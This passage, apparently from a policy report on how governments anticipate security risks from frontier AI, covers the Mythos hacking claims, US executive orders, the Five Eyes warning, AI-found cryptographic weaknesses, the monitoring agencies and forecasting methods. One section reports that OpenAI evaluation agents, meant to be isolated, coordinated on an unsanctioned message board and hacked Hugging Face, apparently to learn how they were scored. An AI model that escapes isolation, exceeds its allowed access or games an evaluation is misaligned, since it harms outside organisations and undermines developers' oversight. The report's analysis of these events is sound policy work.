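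Warner's quotation became famous through an *Economist* article by Shashank Joshi, who soon wrote that it should not be taken literally and that he should have added caveats. Joshi thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* traced how social media users then misreported an internal test as a breach of the NSA. It also noted that Warner had been arguing for mandatory testing of new models, which gave him a reason to choose a dramatic example.

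Even the cautious version is alarming, since it still involves finding real flaws in secret networks within hours. But the NSA has not published how long skilled human testers take with the same access, so it is hard to judge how alarming the result is.

### Washington's response to Mythos

The government acted several times in June 2026, not always in the same direction. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that let federal agencies vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developers agreed. In a press release, *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026), Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He said the ideas were in President Biden's 2023 order and in three years of intelligence bills passed by his committee. The treasury secretary,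 Scott Bessent, told Warner that the order balanced innovation and safety very well. But if Warner's history is right, officials had been considering this kind of review for about three years, so the delay was a failure to act.

Ten days after signing the order, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and a more limited public version called Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. People who were using the models for defence lost access too, and foreign testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to Mythos.

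More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to reverse the decision. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and many of them regularly used other models for similar work. If they were right, the government moved fast but overestimated how exceptional the model was, and the restriction did little to stop attackers.

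In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration, calling its handling of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models haphazard and asking it to explain how it decided which models were dangerous (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the government had fewer people to help others prepare. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American companies and public bodies on their defences, had lost nearly a third of its staff since January 2025 and faced drastic budget cuts, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), another release from the senator's office. This is the clearest evidence that awareness of the threat did not determine government spending.

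### The Five Eyes warning

On June 22, the cybersecurity chiefs of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that frontier models would exceed "current industry expectations" and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

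This counts against the claim that security officials expect too little from AI, since six of them told business leaders that businesses were expecting too little. Their message is also a textbook strategic warning, because they named no attacker, target or day and asked readers to prepare.

The statement is nearly impossible to score as a forecast, though, because the agencies gave no probability and did not say what would happen within months. CyberScoop took them to mean that hacking abilities like those of Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak would be broadly available to the public within the year. They may have meant that, but the published statement contains no model names and no prediction about public access.

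The agencies' advice was more definite than their prediction. They told organisations to disconnect systems that did not need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, limit access to critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that none of this was new. All of it would be worth doing even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, so it matters less that the prediction came without a probability.

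The agencies published the statement more than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when readers of technology news already knew that AI could find large numbers of flaws. But the agencies were warning about wider use of such abilities, and the statement may have come in time for that.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A month later, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. No human directed the attack. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

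Security practitioners had considered something like this possible. The typical respondent to IST's survey saw a one-in-three chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, though some may not have been thinking of a break-in that people later stopped.

The Five Eyes agencies warned about "malicious actors" and adversaries who use AI, but did not mention agents that attack a company while their developer is testing them. A security manager who read the statement in June would have prepared for criminals and foreign spies. Much of that preparation would also have helped against the agents, because limiting outside connections and practising how to contain a breach help against any intruder. Davis reports a standard that judges a warning system by the country's readiness, and by that standard the agencies could be wrong about the attacker and still have given useful advice.

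OpenAI was in a far better position than any government to see the attack coming, because the early evidence was on its own computers. In a report on August 26, the company said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That suggests it failed to judge or act on internal signs. Government agencies could notice little unless OpenAI told them. The June executive order offered limited help, since it set up a voluntary review before a model's public release, and an accident can happen while a company is still testing.

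The incident led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI. The most forceful official response came from the state of California, which sued OpenAI on November 16, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The suit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case goes to trial, lawyers may establish who at OpenAI saw what, and when.

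Industry responded with its own warning on August 27, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and more than 100 other companies published an open letter saying that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Several signatories sell the AI models in question, security products, or both. The Five Eyes agencies had also said "months" two months earlier. Because these warnings give no specific date, they can be repeated indefinitely, and people who hear them often enough may stop believing them.

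### The weaknesses in cryptography

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the result could take longer than the age of the universe. If someone finds a shortcut, everyone who relies on that problem has to switch to a different one, because updating a single piece of software isn't enough. Governments have been organising such a switch for years because a large quantum computer could solve some of the problems in use today. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, depend on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

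On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave a public sign that AI might cause similar trouble. It described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Neither attack affected any system in use.

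Outside experts took the results seriously. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that the attack on HAWK was easy to check because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and get the keys within hours. The AES result needed much more expert attention. Green was fairly cheerful about the results, and argued in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that if AI was going to become good at breaking codes, the ideal time was in the middle of a switch to new ones.

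An analyst who read these posts in July could reasonably have predicted that AI would soon find a weakness in an algorithm people were already using, but not which one, because she would have had to find the weakness herself to know that.

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found such weaknesses and told the American government. On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three offices said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The same day, the NSA (2026) urged the owners of the most sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum methods.

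These two messages are consistent, because the NSA's reasons can justify hurrying even if nobody can break the encryption yet. Adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a secret that has to last twenty years is at risk as soon as someone records it. Some equipment also has its cryptography built in and will take years to replace.

In an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, called the NSA's warning "quite rare" and said it had surprised him. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said his agency had learned of the discovery earlier, from the Americans through classified channels. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic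 research* (Martin, 2026), Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid, expected that criminals would remain unable to use it, and left Britain's deadlines for the switch unchanged.

Much of the work was already under way because officials had been preparing for quantum computers, and that preparation turned out to help against mathematics done by AI too. About 70 percent of British internet traffic had post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse, and the NSA had announced further measures under an executive order on quantum computing before the December warning. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the new American standards rely on different mathematical principles and don't share the weaknesses.

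This was partly luck. Post-quantum methods are newer, and AI is testing them too, as the attack on HAWK showed. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported that lattices may be a weaker foundation than experts had thought, though not so weak that anyone should stop using them.

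The two findings were easy to confuse, and the government did little to clear up the confusion. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) described how NIST, the agency responsible for civilian standards, waited until late on December 3 to post a short statement that named no algorithms, and did not link to it from its home page. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. With few details available, people online predicted that banks would be open to attack within days. Specialists interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

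Naming the algorithm would show attackers where to look, but secrecy left a hospital's technology manager unable to tell whether her most exposed system was on the list. The NSA's answer was to have organisations inventory all the cryptography they use, which is sensible but slow.

Whether the American government responded promptly is unknown, because the companies have withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, saying only that they made them "in recent months" and reported them promptly. Officials took about four months to warn the public if they heard in August, but about two weeks if they heard in mid-November, which would be fast for three agencies that had to check the mathematics and agree on what to say.

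### Where each case went wrong

| Case | Noticing | Judging | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, December 2024 to January 2025 | Specialists and some Pentagon staff knew of the company; senior policymakers said they were surprised | Main failure: OpenAI expected an American company to catch up first, and officials seem to have expected the same | No known warning to leaders beforehand; broad AI plan six months later |
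| Mythos and AI-enabled hacking, April to August 2026 | Little sign of failure; agencies tested the model | The Five Eyes agencies warned of rapid change; experts disputed that Mythos was exceptional | Main failure: late, voluntary reviews, cuts at CISA, and a ban that also hit defenders |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The early evidence was inside OpenAI | The June warning concerned people who use AI to attack | OpenAI could have reacted sooner; California sued in November |
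| Cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026 | Public precursors in July; the companies told the US government first | American and British officials saw a real problem but no immediate threat | Switch already under way for another reason; any delay before the warning is unknown |

The entries for noticing and judging are the least certain, because they rely on what outsiders can see of a largely secret process. An agency may have written an excellent paper on DeepSeek in October 2024 that no senior official read. Officials may also have had reason to claim surprise, since admitting they were warned would lead people to ask what they did about it. It is also possible that no agency wrote such a paper. The public evidence is consistent with each of these possibilities.

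The secrets that do come out are not representative either. Warner, in support of a policy he favoured, repeated one sentence from what Rudd told him. An anonymous official then corrected it, and nobody outside government can check either account. Successes are even less likely to become public. If the NSA used Mythos to find and repair a flaw before a foreign service could exploit it, the agency would have good reason to keep it secret.

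The NSA breaks codes as well as making them, so outsiders cannot know whether it had already found some of these cryptographic weaknesses and kept them for its own use. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new suggests that Britain, at least, had not known about them.

Declassification may settle some of this in a few decades, but only if the files contain specific forecasts. Historians can show that the CIA was wrong about the Soviet bomb because its analysts wrote down a date, "mid-1953". If nobody in the agencies wrote down in 2024 how likely a Chinese company was to match o1, and by when, historians won't be able to tell even from the complete files whether the agencies saw DeepSeek coming.

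## Who in government watches frontier AI, and what can they see?

In the United States, intelligence agencies watch foreign AI, a small office in the Commerce Department tests American models under agreements with their developers, and a Pentagon committee is supposed to study how AI may develop next. Britain gives much of this work to a single institute. Nearly all of these bodies depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models. Their published orders and reports describe what governments have asked officials to look for but reveal much less about what officials have found.

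### The annual threat assessments

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, publishes their joint view of the threats to the country each year. The main passage on AI in its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) is in the chapter on China. The agencies judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy for becoming the most influential AI power by 2030, and that its army "probably" planned to use language models to create fake news and impersonate people.

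A directive gave all the intelligence agencies a common vocabulary for probability, in which the words have official meanings. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026), an essay by a former CIA analyst and a former FBI official, mentions this directive. In 2025 the agencies used the vocabulary in judgments about China's intentions, but they did not estimate how likely China's strategy was to succeed or when AI would gain any particular capability.

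A year later, the assessment gave AI its own section. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compared three years of assessments and found AI far more prominent in the latest one, although AI-made disinformation, a large concern in 2024, was almost absent. The AI section of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) gives no probabilities, and the only future date it mentions is again 2030, when China hopes to lead in AI. The agencies expected AI's impact to increase "during the coming years", a forecast too vague to evaluate with a Brier score.

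The intelligence agencies were more specific about other subjects in the same assessment. They projected that the number of missiles able to reach the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and judged that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. Missiles are easier to forecast, since analysts can watch test launches and have been counting launchers since the 1950s. ODNI describes the assessment as mainly about the coming year, but that does not excuse the lack of a long-range AI forecast, because the missile projection also looks well beyond that period.

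The agencies finished the 2026 text in mid-March, a few weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. They wrote that AI had the potential to influence cyber operations, but their separate section on cyber threats doesn't mention AI. They expected the threat to encryption to come from quantum computers. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told senators that month about criminals who had used an AI tool in an extortion campaign, but her office published no estimate of how quickly such tools would improve.

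A classified paper may contain such an estimate, so the public assessment is weak evidence of what the agencies believe. But the public assessment is the version that hospitals and power companies can read.

The Pentagon also reports to Congress every year on China's military, and its latest report mostly looked back on AI developments. Officials released it just before Christmas 2025 and wrote that Chinese progress on language models in 2024 had narrowed the gap with the United States (DefenseScoop, 2025), which investors had already concluded in January 2025.

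### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

The AI Futures Steering Committee has the mandate closest to tracking frontier AI. The U.S. Congress told the Pentagon to create it by April 1, 2026, and to have it prepare policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" systems. The committee must study forecasts for frontier models, AI agents and new kinds of chip, along with the infrastructure future systems would need. It must also assess where America's adversaries are heading with AI and suggest defences.

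The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The other members include the second-highest officer of each service and the officials in charge of research, purchasing, intelligence and finance. The committee is well suited to acting on a warning because its members could change the Pentagon's plans if they believed it.

The committee looks less suited to producing one. Its members are already among the busiest people in Washington, and the law gives them no dedicated staff or budget and does not require a forecaster on the committee. The quality of its work will depend on who drafts its papers.

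The committee seems to have published nothing so far, and there is no obvious public record of its meetings. The only report Congress has asked for is due on January 31, 2027. The main part must be public, and will be a good test of whether the Pentagon is willing to give dates and probabilities. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027.

### Two orders from June 2026

Two documents President Trump issued that June affect what the government can see. One, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mostly about adopting AI, but it also requires the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, from chips and data centres to models, uses and policies. It includes no similar order to assess where American models are heading.

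In one of its purchasing instructions, the White House gave the agencies 120 days to speed up their buying of advanced models, so that their staff would have AI as capable as the public's. Some officials therefore had worse AI at work than they could have rented at home. Those who knew AI mainly from their office computers would have had an out-of-date idea of it and may have underestimated it.

The memorandum also orders a training course to keep staff informed about the current frontier, including what AI can't do. The course should help them notice developments if it is kept up to date. At its recent pace, METR's time horizon would double three times in the year after October 2026, leaving a course written that month out of date.

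The other document was the executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, Trump told the NSA and other agencies to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and the NSA's director decides which models are strong enough to qualify for review. A frontier model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens, or at speeding up AI research, would not qualify.

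Developers of qualifying models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The White House delayed the signing because of worries that the original order could make American companies less competitive, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under the final order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release.

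### The office that tests models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the civilian office that tests frontier models. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In May 2026, MeriTalk reported that CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, which it had since renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

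The new agreements cover tests before and after a model's release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may also supply models with some or all of their safeguards removed. If a public model refuses to write code for breaking into a computer, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the request. A version without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after stealing the model or getting around its restrictions.

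The office's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the office had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called it "tiny" and said it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

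The centre's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If political staff see the results first, testers may hesitate to write something unwelcome. But a worrying result might also reach the president sooner. Because the research is unpublished, outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

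The centre's future isn't secure either. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, an administration can reorganise the centre as it likes.

### Britain, Canada and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute combines the testing, monitoring and briefing that Washington has split among several offices. But the most important companies are American, and despite its skill at testing, the institute lost access to Mythos when Washington imposed restrictions on Anthropic in June.

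Canada has a safety institute too, and a government foresight office called Policy Horizons Canada. In 2024, that office listed 35 disruptions that could upset the country's plans, including AI running wild, and rated each by likelihood, timing and impact. Making such a list takes few resources and gets officials thinking about events outside their usual work, but they can't learn from it how capable the next model will be.

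The European Union's AI Office, unlike the American testers, can demand information from AI companies, but it has no role in national security. If its officials learn something alarming from a company, they may have to find a national government willing to treat it as a security matter.

### The long-range forecasters who were removed

Until August 2025, the American intelligence agencies had a small team that looked decades ahead, the Strategic Futures Group in the National Intelligence Council. It wrote a public report called *Global Trends* every four years. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard closed the group as part of a reorganisation meant to shrink her office by nearly half.

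In a fact sheet giving its reasons, ODNI said that the group had neglected its purpose and that officials had used it to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote political views. ODNI gave no examples from the draft, so readers of the fact sheet can't check this conclusion.

One complaint was that the draft's agenda ran counter to all of the president's national security priorities. That objection was fair if analysts had included policy advice in a forecast. But analysts should be able to make forecasts that contradict a president's priorities, and those who saw a team closed partly over this complaint might well become more cautious about what they predicted.

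Curlee and Feinberg don't discuss the Strategic Futures Group, but they accuse Gabbard's office of the same thing it had accused the analysts of. They write that in May 2025 her chief of staff pressed the head of the National Intelligence Council to "rethink" an assessment of a Venezuelan gang that had undercut the administration's case in court, and that Gabbard removed him after he refused. Their essay is openly hostile to her and her successor, but its account of the episode is specific enough to check.

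When ODNI cut back its centres for cyber threats and weapons proliferation in 2025, it argued that the Council already did their work. But by July 2026, according to Curlee and Feinberg, the new acting director had dismissed at least 21 of the Council's career staff, "all but liquidating" it. The Council also coordinates the annual threat assessment. If Curlee and Feinberg are right, ODNI's justification for the earlier cuts largely no longer holds.

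For AI, losing the analysts who wrote *Global Trends* matters more than losing the report itself. The report came out every four years, and METR's time horizon could double twelve times between editions. But the analysts were allowed to spend months on questions that weren't urgent. ODNI cut back other long-range work too, telling IARPA, the agency that had funded the forecasting tournaments, to concentrate on near-term problems.

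The Pentagon lost a similar team earlier that year. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment and asked for a plan to rebuild it around his priorities. The office had compared America's long-term military position with its rivals' since the 1970s. Such a comparison would be useful for AI because it requires both secret information about foreign developers and an accurate picture of American ones.

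### What limits their view

The intelligence agencies are built to spy on foreigners. After Congress exposed abuses by the FBI and CIA in the 1970s, new rules restricted what the agencies could collect on Americans, and the rules also protect American companies. The CIA can try to recruit a source inside a laboratory in Hangzhou, but it can't spy freely on one in San Francisco. As a result, the agencies best at collecting secrets focus on foreign developers, who are behind, and mostly have to ask the leading American developers for information. There are good reasons for these limits. Curlee and Feinberg fear that officials will turn the agencies' tools on political opponents, and a general licence to spy on technology companies would make that easier.

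When the government relies on asking, it sees only what a company is ready to show. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, uses it for its own research until June and gives it to partners in July. Under the executive order, the government might first test the model in June, after the developer had used it for five months to help build its successor. The developer could involve officials sooner but doesn't have to, though the order also lets companies ask about models still under development. If the developer kept the model for its own use, the 30-day window might never open.

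Chinese developers also have private models, and they will not let American officials test them. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the real gap with China could be "smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". Spies might be able to find out which, but they would need to know what to steal, and someone at headquarters would need to understand it.

People who can do that are scarce in government. In December 2025, the Trump administration launched the Tech Force, a programme to bring technologists into federal agencies. Six months later it had taken on ten people, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump's memorandum tells agencies to use special hiring and pay rules, and to start building a reserve of outside AI experts to call on when needed. The reserve is a sensible idea,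 but many of its members would presumably work, or hope to work, for the companies the government wants to understand.

Urgent work also displaces long-range work. The agencies completed their 2026 threat assessment during an American and Israeli military campaign against Iran. The White House is eager to know what Tehran will do tomorrow, but no official has to make a decision tomorrow because of what AI might do in 2029. The CIA had the same problem with the Soviet bomb in the 1940s. One way to protect long-range work is to give it to separate teams, but the government has been closing them.

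Even good testers can't check everything that companies tell them. CAISI and its British counterpart run their own tests, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) goes too far when it argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they have chosen. But while testers can learn from a model whether it can break into a computer, they can't learn from it whether the developer has a stronger one, how much computing power went into the model, or how far the model has sped up the company's research. METR studied that last question at Anthropic, but its readers have to take much of the evidence on trust.

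The Federation of American Scientists' later *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warned against accepting important AI outputs on "institutional faith". The warning also applies to government testing, because the NSA's tests are classified and CAISI has gone quiet. The public now has to trust both the companies and the officials who check them.

### How much does early access help?

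The best counterargument is that the government sees more than it used to. Five leading American developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models. OpenAI briefed officials before releasing o1, and the intelligence agencies have tried Mythos on their own networks. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about the weaknesses in cryptography before telling the public. In these cases, officials had information that no outside forecaster could have had.

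If METR's horizon doubles every four months, 30 days is a quarter of a doubling, so a model seen a month early would have a horizon only about 19 percent longer than the best one already out. That does little to help an official judge what AI will do in two years. Early access helps more when a company holds a model back from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or when the official needs a month to repair software before criminals get the same tool.

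The tests could also become more valuable as results accumulate. An office that ran the same tests on every model from five companies, with the safeguards off, would soon have its own record of progress, covering dangers that METR doesn't measure. It could use that record to make and check forecasts. But this takes stable staff and consistent tests from year to year, which are hard to maintain in an office that loses its director after three months and changes its name again by November.

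So early access mostly helps officials notice what has just become possible. It helps less with judging what comes next, because that requires knowing how the companies' internal work is going, and the agreements let the companies decide whether to share most of that information.

### Depending on the companies

When officials rely on a company for information, they can adopt its mistakes. Officials who relied on OpenAI's briefing about o1 would have known when to expect a rival but would have looked for it in the wrong country. Someone with a different source, such as an analyst who read Chinese technical papers, would have been a useful check.

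Companies also have reasons to slant what they tell officials. A developer that wants a government contract, or tighter limits on chip sales to China, may gain from describing its models as powerful and its rivals as close behind. If it fears regulation, it may prefer to describe the same models as safe and ordinary. It can do either without lying, by choosing which results to show first. Officials can guard against this by comparing several companies' accounts, which is one advantage of having five testing agreements, but comparison helps little if all five companies have the same interest.

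The government also buys AI from companies it monitors. Trump's memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly go against its policies on military and intelligence use of AI. It allows exceptions of up to a year, and possible grounds include testing arrangements and the sharing of threat intelligence. The drafters seem to have realised that a contract dispute could also make the government lose its view of a company's models.

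The companies have a similar difficulty. A company that tells officials about a dangerous new ability may face restrictions, as Anthropic did in June when the government limited who could use its newest models. It may still report the ability, because silence could look much worse after an accident. But it has to make that decision each time, and the June order doesn't require it to tell the government anything.

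Congress could change this by requiring companies to report specified findings, which the intelligence agencies could receive without spying on anyone. For now, the government depends on the companies' goodwill. That worked for the cryptographic weaknesses, where both companies reported the danger, but less well for the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI itself was slow to react, because officials cannot ask to see a warning sign that the company hasn't recognised.

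## How could forecasts of security-relevant AI be made better?

AI companies will keep some things from governments, but officials could forecast better with the information they already have. They would need to ask precise questions, answer with probabilities and check the answers later. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman describe one method for organising this work, which RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus developed together. Analysts imagine several futures and break each one into the forces behind it and the signs that it is happening. They turn the signs into questions for a crowd of forecasters, and revise the futures as the answers change.

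### Turning a worry into a question

"Hostile states will use AI to attack our power grid" is a reasonable worry but a poor forecast. It has no date, so no event could ever prove it wrong. A better version might be:

*By December 31, 2028, will the government of any country other than the United States and China have an AI system that can break into the control network of a typical power company without step-by-step human help?*

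Several words in the question still need definitions. "Typical" could mean a replica network with the defences most American power companies have on that date. "Can break in" could mean the system starts with one employee's stolen password and succeeds in at least three of ten attempts. "Have" could mean the government runs the system on its own computers, so that no foreign company can switch it off. Because a state with such a tool would hide it, a panel of specialists with access to classified intelligence could decide the answer in spring 2029 and review it in 2031.

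Forecasting whether Washington will publicly accuse a state of an AI-run attack on a power company would be a poor way to track whether states have the ability to carry out such an attack, even though anyone could check the answer in the news. The answer would depend on whether American officials wanted to make an accusation, and a state could have the ability for years without using it.

Agachi and colleagues keep the questions with the highest "value of information", meaning those whose answers would most improve a decision. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a similar method, designed both for analysts who want the detailed result of each question and for senior officials who want an overall view. Forecasters therefore need to track how the small questions add up to the large one.

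### A worked forecast

The power-company question is hard to answer as a single question because it mixes computer science, espionage, politics and the habits of utilities. It splits into four parts, which different people can forecast. The numbers below are all illustrative.

| Factor | What has to be true by the end of 2028 | Low | Central | High | Overall forecast if only this factor changes |
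|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Some AI system, anywhere, can break into a power company defended as in December 2026 | 75% | 90% | 98% | 15–20% |
| Access | At least one of the other states can run a system that capable on its own computers | 25% | 50% | 80% | 9–29% |
| Intent | At least one state with access turns it into a tool for attack | 60% | 80% | 90% | 14–20% |
| Defence | The tool still works against the defences of December 2028 | 30% | 50% | 70% | 11–25% |

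Each probability assumes that the factors above it have come true. The 50 percent for defence, for example, is the chance that the tool works if a state has built one. The central forecast is the product of the four:

0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.18, or 18 percent

Words like "likely" would have been too imprecise for this. In American intelligence reports, "likely" officially covers anything from 55 to 80 percent (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022, *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*). If an analyst called all four factors "likely", the overall chance could be anywhere from 9 to 41 percent. When Ciocca and colleagues asked officials and former analysts what "moderately likely" meant, most answers fell between 50 and 75 percent.

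Reasonable people could disagree about every row of the table. Using all the low values gives 3 percent, and using all the high values gives 49 percent. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplying parts is especially sensitive to correlated errors, which push several estimates the wrong way at once. For example, an analyst who is too impressed by AI may overrate capability, access and intent.

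The errors can also offset each other. An analyst who expects rapid AI progress may think that power companies will use the same models to repair their software. She would combine the high values for the first three factors with the low value for defence and get 21 percent. A colleague who expects slow progress everywhere would combine the low values for the first three with the high value for defence and get 8 percent. They disagree about nearly everything in the table, but their forecasts are much closer together than 3 and 49 percent.

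An analyst can also make almost anything look improbable by adding steps, since eight steps with an 80 percent chance each multiply to 17 percent. The usual mistake is to forget that an event can happen in several ways. If ten states each had an independent 7 percent chance of access, the chance that at least one would get it would be about 52 percent. Their chances are actually linked, because all ten could get access on the same day if a developer published a capable enough model for anyone to download.

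The last column of the table shows what to investigate first. Disagreement about access changes the overall forecast by about 20 percentage points, more than any other factor. Analysts can study access by measuring how long downloadable models take to match the best private ones, and by finding out how well developers protect their models from theft. Defence comes second, and a government can change it as well as study it. Intent matters little here because only one of many states has to want the tool. It might matter most if the question were about one named country.

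### Indicators and updates

An indicator is a sign, chosen in advance, that a forecast development is getting closer. Choosing it early makes it harder to explain away when it appears. Suppose the analysts' indicator for access is that, by the end of June 2027, a model anyone can download gets halfway through the test, from the stolen password to an administrator's account. They give this a 60 percent chance if some state will have access by the end of 2028, and a 20 percent chance if none will.

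The sign is three times as likely to appear in a world with access as in one without. If it appears, the odds of access rise from even to 3 to 1, or 75 percent, and with the other factors unchanged the overall forecast rises from 18 to 27 percent. If June passes without the sign, the chance of access falls to 33 percent and the overall forecast to 12 percent. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show why analysts should review a forecast on fixed dates as well as after big news, since six months without news can also be evidence.

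Usable indicators of AI capability already exist. According to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*, AI's success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks in British government tests rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025. At that pace, the rate will soon approach 100 percent and stop being informative, so the testers need harder tasks ready. Each indicator also needs a named person to watch it, because an organisation can know that a danger is possible without continuously checking for it. Langan Riekhof and Lin call such dangers "known unknowns".

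### What other methods can add

Extending a trend is most useful for forecasting capability. In April 2026, it would have produced a better forecast of METR's time horizon than the typical AI expert or superforecaster did. But a trend in test scores contains no information about theft, a government's motives or how often a power company updates its software.

Expert panels can cover these gaps if they include the right experts. An engineer at a power company may know its defences well but never have used a frontier model, while an AI researcher may have the opposite problem. It makes sense to have experts forecast the factors they know and then read one another's reasons. RAND's review of AGI forecasting found all the main methods immature, so it is also sensible to use more than one.

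Intelligence agencies already use structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for challenging one's own reasoning. An analyst might list the assumptions behind a judgment, or check each piece of evidence against several explanations. Listing assumptions ought to expose ones like the CIA's about Soviet uranium in 1947. But Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that the most deeply held assumptions are the hardest to list because they don't feel like assumptions.

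The evidence for structured analytic techniques is thin. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a preliminary review of a small sample, found that the minority of reports that used them covered a broader range of outcomes. That is encouraging, but a report can cover more outcomes without being more accurate, and careful analysts may be more likely to use the techniques. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes that agencies add probabilities and well-designed questions to their existing procedures. This would also make the procedures easier to test.

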